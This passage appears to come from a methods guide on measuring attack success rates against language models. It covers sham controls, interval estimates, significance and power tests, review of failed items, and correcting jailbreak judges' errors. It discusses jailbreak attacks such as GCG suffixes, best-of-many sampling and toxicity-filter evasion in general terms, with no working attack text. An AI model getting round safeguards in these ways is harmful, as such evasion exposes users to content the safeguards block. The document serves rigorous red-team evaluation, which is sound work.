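Counting only the items the model initially got right also selects on a result, but in the opposite direction, and it produces the noise floor described earlier. In the pool of 600, that floor is about 13%. In the hard subset of 130, the model gets 61 items right on the fresh baseline run and then fails about 17 of those on the next run, so the floor is 28%.

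A fresh sham run cancels this bias on average, because about as many items fail by chance in it as in the attacked run. This no longer works if the team also uses the sham run to choose items. If it drops every item that failed with the harmless edit and calculates the ASR on the rest, the sham failure rate is zero by construction, but chance failures in the attacked run still count as attack successes.

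The two runs also need the same computing conditions. Even a model set to always pick the most likely next token can change its answers, because servers process requests in batches and batching slightly alters the arithmetic. Xu and colleagues ran the unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems at this setting and got 9 losses and 6 gains. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed with 64 requests in progress at once, and 4 changed when they sent requests one at a time. A team that sends its sham requests one by one and its attacked requests in bulk could therefore see more answers change under attack even if the attack had no effect. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* avoids such differences by starting both arms of a comparison together and running them in the same item order.

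### Put an honest interval around the rate

Even a fair subset gives an uncertain rate if it is small. Machado and colleagues looked through 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that only about 10% used statistical methods to analyse the ASR, or about 5% by a stricter count. The interval that researchers most often report is the normal approximation. For a rate *r* on *n* items, it is

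*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

This confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. In the 60-item example, 7 of the 33 initially correct items failed under attack, which gives a 95% interval of 7% to 35% for the attack success rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on small sets. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often an interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed items, also fell short of 95%.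 On small sets, the normal-approximation interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%, and it has zero width when every item passes.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which stayed close to the intended coverage. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

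(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 7 failures in 33 this becomes

(0.212 + 0.058 ± 1.96 × 0.0771) / 1.116 = 0.107 to 0.378

The ASR of 21% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 38%.

The Bayesian interval initially assumes that all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data. The result is a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of failures plus one and the number of passes plus one, here Beta(8, 27). Its middle 95% runs from 10.7% to 37.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Python's SciPy library calculates both intervals.

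The Bayesian interval depends on the distribution it assumes for the true rates, and the main simulation favours it by drawing the rates from that same uniform distribution. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is also safe but wider than necessary.

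If none of the 33 items had failed, the normal approximation would give an interval from 0% to 0%. But with a true failure rate of *q*, the chance of no failures in 33 independent items is (1 − *q*)³³. This reaches 5% at

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) = 8.7%

So a test with no failures still allows a true failure rate as high as about 9%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Similarly, Xu and colleagues call a problem with no correct answers in 128 attempts "unreached" rather than unsolvable, because the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

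All these intervals treat the items as a random sample from a larger population, here all the items that the same procedure could have selected as hard. They don't account for biased selection or errors in the answer key.

### Test the attack against its control

The team can use McNemar's test to check whether the attack did more than a harmless edit, which an interval around the ASR doesn't show. The test uses only the items whose results differ between the two runs. If the attack had no more effect than the harmless edit, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either run.

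Between the cleaned and attacked runs there were 7 losses and 3 gains. The p-value is the chance that ten coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3, in either direction:

*p* = 2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.34

Between the sham and attacked runs, 5 items failed only under attack and 2 only with the harmless edit:

*p* = 2 × (21 + 7 + 1)/128 = 0.45

Neither result is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but this does not show that the attack is harmless. Ten differing items would have to split at least 9 to 1 to reach the threshold, and seven would all have to go the same way. With five or fewer, no split can reach it. The excess ASR of 9 points has a rough 95% interval from −6 to +24 points, so the data are compatible with a slight benefit or serious damage. The interval is probably too narrow because it uses the normal approximation. For paired comparisons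 on small sets, Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods had reliable coverage, and they provide a Python library for these methods.

The calculation above is the exact version of McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, runs it with one SciPy call, `binomtest(b, b+c, 0.5)`, where *b* and *c* are the two counts of differing items. An approximate version is common for large samples. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, switches to the exact version when fewer than 25 items differ.

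The choice between the approximate and exact versions of the test can matter even on a large benchmark. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag. The gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 with the approximate test and 0.054 with the exact one. A team that calculates both before choosing could therefore decide whether the gap counts as significant at the 0.05 level.

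### How many items a test needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Kotawala gives a formula for the number of paired items needed for 80% power at a 5% threshold:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²)/δ²

In an attack test, δ is the excess ASR and *d* is the share of initially correct items whose results differ between the sham and attacked runs. In the example, δ is 3/33 and *d* is 7/33, which gives about 194 initially correct items. The exact test is slightly more conservative, so the team needs 200 or a few more. The model got 33 of 60 items right before the attack, so the hard subset would need about 360 items to include 200 initially correct ones.

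This estimate is uncertain because it rests on seven items. If the split had been 4 to 3 instead of 5 to 2, the formula would have given about 1,800 items. A team should therefore plan around the smallest excess ASR that would matter to it. If 21% of the items differ, detecting an excess of 10 points takes about 160 initially correct items, and detecting 15 points takes about 66. Kotawala notes that calculating power from the observed gap after the test adds no information, because the result follows from the p-value.

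Many standard sample-size calculators assume two independent samples. Multiplying their output by one minus the correlation between the runs, to correct for pairing, can give too few items. Kotawala tried this with five tools and formulas on a problem that needs 1,028 items, and three gave 515.

Small tests can also give false alarms. Xu and colleagues measured whether self-training made a model less willing to refuse harmful requests. With 10 prompts, refusals seemed to fall by 10 points, but the drop disappeared with 50. In three repeats of the measurement, the change was −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant. If they had run only that repeat, they could have published it as a safety finding. Using all three, they concluded that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

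When no more hard items are available, running each existing item more times helps only partly, because it can't show how well the attack would work on other hard items.

### Items that share a source

The calculations so far treat items as independent. Many hard subsets contain several variants of one source problem, and a model that fails one variant is likely to fail the others. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the *design effect*:

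design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of variants per source and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a test that fills templates of school mathematics problems with different details. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only about half the time. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74.

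If the 60 hard items were three variants each of 20 source problems, with the same correlation, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.74 = 2.48. The 60 items would give about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval for accuracy would need to be about 1.6 times as wide. But the 0.74 comes from one small mathematics model and may not apply to other models or test sets. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Qiu found that differences between the 12 code repositories accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results.

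A team can estimate ρ from earlier runs of similar systems, but often not from the test itself, because a small set has too few sources. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two repositories and resampled whole repositories to get an interval, the intervals covered the right score 53% of the time, and when the tasks came from one repository, the intervals never covered it.

Comparing attack with sham requires the correlation between differences, not between scores, because two variants can be equally hard and still respond differently to an attack. Kotawala calculated this correlation for pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, grouping the questions by subject. It was usually close to zero. For one pair it was 0.036, and because each subject had about 859 questions, even this small correlation raised the number of questions needed to confirm the gap from 432 to 13,621.

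For a very small set, it is simpler to average the results within each source problem and analyse the 20 averages. If the team develops the attack on some items and measures it on others, all variants of a source problem should go on the same side of the split. In an early version of Qiu's analysis, most of the original questions behind the development set also appeared in the held-out set at another level of difficulty. The main result held under a clean split, but one of the corrections worked less well than it had seemed to.

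### Many attacks on one subset

A team that tries 20 useless attacks, each tested at a 5% threshold, has up to a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The best attack's measured ASR is also likely to be higher than its true rate. If ten attacks each have a true rate of 20% on 33 items and their results vary independently, the best of them will score about 31% on average. Before quoting a rate for the best attack, the team should run it again, preferably on items that weren't used to choose it.

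The Bonferroni correction guards against false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. One attack on the small subset would reach it only if at least ten items differed between sham and attack, all in the same direction. Large effects on large sets easily remain significant after the correction. Machado and colleagues report 20 comparisons for their encoding attack, in which they switched one part of the prompt on or off. Of these, 18 have p-values below 0.05, and 15 have p-values below 0.0025.

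Bonferroni can be too strict when a team is looking for individual broken items. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among everything the test flags. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used it to compare versions of commercial models on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if it passed an exact test under this procedure and shifted by at least 20 percentage points.

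Xu and Wu then shuffled the labels showing which model gave each answer and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. On every benchmark, at least 95% of these repetitions found no changed questions. With the real labels, GPT-5.5 was 7.3 points more accurate than GPT-5.4 on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but it did reliably worse on 6% of them. An attack study can run the same check by shuffling the sham and attacked labels within each item.

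### Fix the analysis before the first run

The corrections work only if the team counts every comparison it might have reported. Before the first attacked run, it should therefore write down the item list, exclusion rules, denominator, number of attempts, scoring rule, planned tests and stopping point. It also has to decide which comparisons to correct together. Kotawala sets these groups before looking at any p-values.

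Scoring rules show how much this can matter. Xu and Wu scored an instruction-following test both strictly and loosely, with the loose score allowing some formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. They had already chosen the strict score as primary because software can't use a reply it can't read. A team that chose between the two after seeing the results could report a serious decline or almost none.

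Failed calls also need a rule. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, a stalled connection to one of the services gets one retry before it counts as a timeout, and only the first scored reply counts. The study also recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of one set of evaluation files before any model saw them, so any later edit could be detected.

A team that checks the p-value after every batch of items, and stops when it falls below 0.05, will see far more than 5% false positives. Some statistical methods remain valid under constant checking, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they roughly doubled the number of items needed. A small in-house test usually needs fewer items if the team chooses the number in advance and checks the p-value once.

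A team can still follow up a surprising result by reporting it as exploratory and testing it again on new runs.

### When one failure is enough

A single item can give strong evidence even when the totals don't. In the repeated runs, the model got one item right 19 times out of 20 with the harmless edit and 4 times out of 20 under attack. Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a p-value of about 0.000002. Multiplying by 60 to correct for searching all 60 items still gives only about 0.0001. The p-value of 0.45 for the whole set doesn't weaken this result, because it comes from a test of the average item.

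A confirmed, repeatable failure like this is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, such as a company's claim that no text in a document can make its assistant delete files. It also matters when attackers can choose the input, because they can reuse an attack that works and don't need it to work on other items. If a single failure would do serious harm, the company will want to fix it without waiting to test 200 more items.

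The team should still confirm the failure on fresh runs, with an equal number of sham runs. If the attack then succeeds in 20 out of 20 new attempts, the failure rate for that item under those settings is above 86%, with one-sided 95% confidence. This result gives almost no information about how many other items would fail.

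## Inspect each failure and test the judge

Statistical tests assume that every answer was graded correctly. In the 60-item example, 7 of the model's 33 initially correct answers were marked wrong under attack. Any of those 7 could come from the attack changing the question's meaning, a mistake in the answer key or the parser missing a right answer, so someone has to read the items to find out.

### What to read, and in what order

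The reviewers read every loss, every gain and a similar number of items whose marks didn't change, which here means 7 losses, 3 gains and 7 of the 50 unchanged items. The unchanged items can have the same defects, and reviewing only the losses would bias the rate, as late exclusions do. But even if all seven sampled items are sound, up to 35% of the unchanged items could still be defective, at one-sided 95% confidence. With only 60 items in the set, the team should read them all and sample only from larger sets.

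Reviewers shouldn't know which run a text came from or how the program marked it. An inserted sentence reveals the attack when the other texts have none, so the team should mix the attacked versions with the sham versions and give different versions of an item to different reviewers. It also helps if reviewers see only the question at first and write down their own answer before seeing the key and then the model's full output. Someone who sees the key first may well find reasons to agree with it.

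| Question, in this order | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the attacked item still have the same correct answer? | Call the item invalid and drop it from every run |
| Is the answer key right? | Correct it and re-mark every run |
| Did the parser read the output correctly? | Fix the parser and re-mark every run |
| Does the failure recur when the attacked item runs again? | Label it run-to-run variation |
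| Does the failure disappear with the harmless edit? | Label it fragile under any edit |

A loss is a confirmed adversarial failure if all five answers are yes. The reading has to come before the reruns, because an invalid item can pass both of the later checks. If an attack has changed the correct answer, a good model will give the new answer on every rerun and be scored wrong against the old key. With the harmless edit, the old answer is still correct, so the model will give it and be scored right.

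Suppose the reviewers check all 33 initially correct items. In one loss and one unchanged item, the attack changed which answer is correct, so they remove both. In another loss, the key was wrong and the model moved from the key's answer to the true one. The model's initial answer was therefore wrong, so they remove that item too. In a fourth item, also a loss, the parser missed a right answer, so the item stays in the denominator but no longer counts as a loss. The ASR falls from 7/33 (21%) to 4/30 (13%). If the reviewers confirm all 4 failures with the harmless edit, the sham rate is also 4/30, and the excess ASR falls from 9 points to zero.

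In reruns, 2 of the 4 remaining losses happen about as often with the harmless edit as under attack. The other 2 happen almost every time under attack and almost never otherwise, which confirms them as real adversarial failures. This is consistent with the zero excess, which comes from a single pair of runs in which 2 items happened to fail only with the harmless edit.

The 2 losses that the reruns explained should stay in the ASR. The sham rate already accounts for failures of that kind, so removing them would subtract them twice and wrongly give an excess of 2/30 − 4/30, or −7 points. Only invalid items, wrong answer keys and parsing errors should change the marks. The reruns and the sham comparison help explain individual items.

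### When the attack changes the correct answer

Suppose a question asks how many apples Maria has left after buying 12 and eating 3. Adding "Her brother has 5 apples" only introduces a distraction, but adding "Her brother takes 5 of them" changes the answer from 9 to 4. If the answer key still lists 9, a model that reads carefully gets marked wrong, and one that ignores the new sentence gets marked right. The review can therefore uncover false failures among answers that went from right to wrong, and hidden failures among those still marked right.

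Invalid items are common in some kinds of attack. An attack on a toxicity filter, a program that flags abusive text, succeeds only if the text is still toxic when the filter passes it. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran 25 attack recipes against three such filters and collected 936,742 altered texts that got past them. In one, a complaint about the idiots running a city had become praise for "capable geeks", so the filter was right to pass it. Human annotators read 200 of the raw texts and judged 88.5% of them toxic, so the other 11.5% were not real successes. If the same share applied to a measured ASR of 40%, the true figure would be about 35%.

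Zhu and colleagues then removed duplicates, ungrammatical texts and unnatural ones, and kept only the texts that two models both judged toxic, which left 264,672 texts, or 28%. The 72% rejected is a poor estimate of the share that was invalid, because about half of the raw texts were exact duplicates. The toxicity check alone removed about 137,000 of the 402,000 texts that reached it. Together, the human ratings from before and after that check suggest that roughly three-quarters of the removed texts were still toxic, so an automatic filter like this can discard far more valid texts than invalid ones. However, each set of ratings covers only 200 texts.

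After filtering, the annotators judged 94.2% of a new sample toxic. A perfect toxicity filter would pass the other 5.8%, so it would appear to have an ASR of about 6%. NeMo Guardrails, the most resistant of the four systems tested, scored 8.9% and 7.3% on the two parts of the test set. Invalid texts probably don't explain most of those rates, since the same system wrongly flagged between 50% and 60% of a separate set of harmless texts that attacks had altered to look toxic. Still, two systems with rates this close to 6% would be hard to rank.

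Some attack pipelines check validity with a language model. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used one model to rewrite each problem up to 15 times and a verifier model to classify each attempt by whether the meaning had changed and whether the tested model's answer was wrong. An attempt counted as a success only if the meaning was unchanged and the answer was wrong. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 47% of the GSM8K problems it had first solved, and Llama-3.2-1B failed 94%.

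The procedure checks the right thing, but the search stops at the first attempt the verifier accepts, which favours attempts the verifier has misjudged. If each attempt had a 3% chance of being a changed problem that the verifier wrongly accepted, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one false success 37% of the time. In the main experiments, the same model also rewrote the problems and verified the rewrites. Opoku and Banahene warn that a checker from the same model family as the writer may share the blind spot that caused the fault. Human reviewers should therefore read at least a sample of the accepted rewrites.

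#### Items that keep their answer but become harder

A reworded question can keep the same answer and still be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to the attack. Opoku and Banahene used a script to confirm that their reworded questions kept the same numbers, answers and, for multiple-choice questions, options. They also read the rewordings most likely to be defective, but only after they had the results. They found one ungrammatical question and no changed answers, missing information or added hints.

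Neither check measures difficulty. The best evidence on difficulty comes from their unpublished control questions. In the main audit, accuracy on these questions differed by at most 3.3 points between the first wordings and the rewordings in nine of the ten model-test combinations. In the tenth, accuracy was 8.8 points higher on the rewordings.

Even a small difference in difficulty between two wordings can cause false alarms. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits of models with no prior exposure, using an exact test at the 5% level. The false alarm rate was 3.9% when the two wordings were equally hard, 10.7% when the rewordings were 2 points harder, and 31.5% when they were 5 points harder. No reviewer could spot a 2-point difference by reading, so it has to be measured by running the harmless edit. This is one reason reading the failures can't replace the sham run.

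### When the key or the parser is wrong

If the answer key is wrong, an attack can be counted as successful for moving the model to the correct answer. Suppose a question states that a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and that the bat costs £1 more than the ball, then asks for the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5p, but the key has 10p, a common mistake. In the cleaned run, the model outputs 10p and is marked correct. The attack then rewords the question, which happens to make the model set out the sum properly and output 5p. That answer is marked wrong, so the attack is recorded as a success.

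A wrong key can also hide real damage:

| Change from cleaned to attacked run | Result with the wrong key | Result with the right key |
|---|---|---|
| Key's answer → true answer | Loss | Gain |
| True answer → key's answer | Gain | Loss |
| Key's answer → another wrong answer | Loss | Wrong in both runs |
| True answer → another wrong answer | Wrong in both runs | Loss |

Choosing hard items concentrates these errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the model answers all 30 correctly, so the program marks those answers wrong. If the model also fails 10% of the other 970, a subset built from its failures will contain 127 questions, and 24% of them will have wrong keys, compared with 3% in the full set. Such questions seldom count as initially correct, because the model would have to give the same wrong answer as the key. If it does, any later change to the true answer counts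 as a successful attack.

Reviewers should check outputs for answers that were cut off as well as for unusual formats. Opoku and Banahene first limited each answer to 320 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B reached the limit on 30% of the GSM8K questions, and only 9% of its outputs contained the phrase the parser expected. After they raised the limit to 768 tokens and accepted a second answer format, the model's score on the original questions rose from 71.0% to 93.0%. Because they made both changes at once, the size of each effect is unknown.

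The difference between the original and reworded questions changed only from −0.5 to −0.8 points because the errors had affected both wordings about equally. In an attack test, the effect may be unequal, because a distracting sentence can lengthen the model's working and push more answers past the length limit in the attacked run alone. If reviewers find a cut-off answer among the losses, the team should repeat all the runs with a higher limit. If the deployed product has the same limit, the cut-off answer is a real failure, but the report should say that length caused it.

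### Estimate and correct the judge's errors

Jailbreak tests have no answer key, so the result depends on the judge. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it flags by mistake. Real successes make up α of the outputs and real failures make up 1 − α, so on average

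observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Subtracting FPR from both sides leaves (TPR − FPR) × α on the right, which gives

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can look different. Both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. Yet the observed rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply the following error rates:

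| | TPR | FPR | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with the higher observed rate | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 | (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 |
| System with the lower observed rate | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 | (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 |

The whole 14-point gap comes from the judge, which is too generous with one system's outputs and slightly too strict with the other's. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

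The same thing can happen between a sham run and an attacked run of one system. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR in both runs, the observed excess ASR is (TPR − FPR) times the true excess. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true excess of 20 points would appear as 12, so the judge would understate a real effect but not create one. If the error rates differ between the runs, an attack that does nothing can seem to work.

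Such differences do occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work in which certain garbled or invented responses led common judges to report a success. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may produce more of these responses than a harmless edit would. In another study, the judge flagged responses that contained only special tokens. A third study found that two judges often misclassified a particular type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as compliance, but rarely did so with other models.

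The correction needs estimates of TPR and FPR, which come from labeling a sample of outputs by hand. Each run needs its own sample, which must include outputs the judge did not flag, because any successes it missed are among them. Small samples can give impossible results. If a judge flags 8 of 40 outputs and its estimated TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.30)/0.60, or −17%. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the interval two-thirds wider, before allowing for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR estimates. With 60 requests in each of three runs, there are only 180 outputs, so it is better for people to label all of them and skip the formula.

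#### False positives when the attacker has many tries

Repeated sampling soon produces too many outputs to label by hand, and it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge's false positive rate is 2% and its errors are independent, a request that the model refuses all 50 times still has a 64% chance of being counted as broken under a best-of-50 rule.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, checked how often this kind of error inflated their results. Two people graded 400 outputs that a judge model had flagged as harmful. They agreed with 59% of the flags on outputs from attacks that generated only one response, and with 54% in borderline cases, where the judge had flagged just one of many sampled responses. These figures are the judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct.

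Even so, many of the best-of-50 results survived the correction, because the judge had usually flagged several responses to the same request and only one had to be genuine. For GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to the request, the rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 65% to 62%. The correction may be too small, because it depends on the chance that all the flags for a request are wrong, which is much higher if the judge misreads similar responses in the same way.

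The text and the table also disagree on the one-response results. For the same attack and model, Beyer and colleagues corrected the rate from 32% to 25%, which implies a precision of nearly 80%. Their stated precision of 59% would give a corrected rate of 19%. The exact size of these corrections is therefore unreliable, but the human check still shows that a large share of flags can be wrong even with a judge chosen for its low false positive rate.

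Precision also doesn't carry over from one test to another. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has a precision of 90% when half of the outputs are real successes, but only 50% when a tenth are. Its error rates are the same in both tests, but the second has more failed attacks for it to flag by mistake. A team that applied the precision from a strong attack to a weak one, or to the sham run, would correct too little for false positives.

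### Requests that aren't harmful

Even a perfect judge can't make a test valid if its requests are harmless. The set that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined has 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. In the study that introduced it, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. That study highlighted the political activities category, where jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 although OpenAI prohibited such uses. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy, they found that only one would clearly break it if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

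Subtracting the baseline success rate does not correct for harmless requests in the test set. Suppose 48 of 160 requests are harmless, and the model answers all of those and refuses the other 112. An attack then gets the model to answer half of the 112. The observed success rate rises from 48/160 (30%) to 104/160 (65%), an increase of 35 points, but the attack's success rate on harmful requests is 50%. The increase is smaller because the harmless requests count in the denominator even though the model already answered them before the attack.

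Reviewers should therefore compare each request with a written policy before running it on any model, and ask whether a full answer would break a specific rule. If it would not, they should remove the request from every run. Borderline requests are harder to handle because dropping them would leave the political category with a single item. The team can report them separately to show how much of the attack success rate depends on a disputed reading of the policy.

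### Can reviewers explain failures away?

Manual review lets evaluators excuse results they don't like. Each of the five questions can be used to discount a failure, and in the worked example only 2 of 7 losses remained after review. A company testing its own model has an obvious motive to find that an item was ambiguous or that an answer key was wrong. The author of a new attack has the opposite motive and may be too quick to accept a damaged item as valid.

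Leaving the items unread also biases the result, because hard subsets collect wrong answer keys, so it makes more sense to review them under rules that limit the reviewers' freedom. Blinding removes the easiest route to bias, since a reviewer who can't tell a loss from an unchanged item can't be stricter with one than with the other. The team can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which run each text came from. If most guesses are right, the blinding has failed and the report should say so. The rules must also let reviewers add failures. In the apple example, reviewers who use the corrected answer will find a model that passed only because it ignored a sentence.

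Two reviewers should decide independently, with a third person settling disagreements. Zhu and colleagues used three annotators for each label and a fourth when the vote was not unanimous. Agreement doesn't prove the decisions are right, because both reviewers may make the same mistake or work for the same employer. But disagreements show how much the result depends on judgement. If the reviewers disagree about 3 of the 30 remaining items in the example, and all 3 are among the 4 losses, the ASR is 4/30 (13%) when those items count as valid and 1/27 (4%) when they don't. Publishing both figures is more informative than publishing only the one based on the third person's decisions.

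The strongest safeguard is to publish each decision, with the item's text in every run, the outputs, the key, both reviewers' answers and the reason for any change. Outsiders can then restore an item and recalculate the ASR. Harmful outputs may need restricted access, but the list of decisions can still be public. The report should give the ASR before and after the review, so that readers can use the result without accepting the reviewers' judgement.

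Opoku and Banahene did much of this with their reworded questions. They published the list of items they had read, disclosed that they read them after they had the results, and described the questions as partly read rather than verified. In another part of the study, they kept three items that a language model had flagged as possibly defective and reported that dropping them would have changed the estimate by at most half a point.
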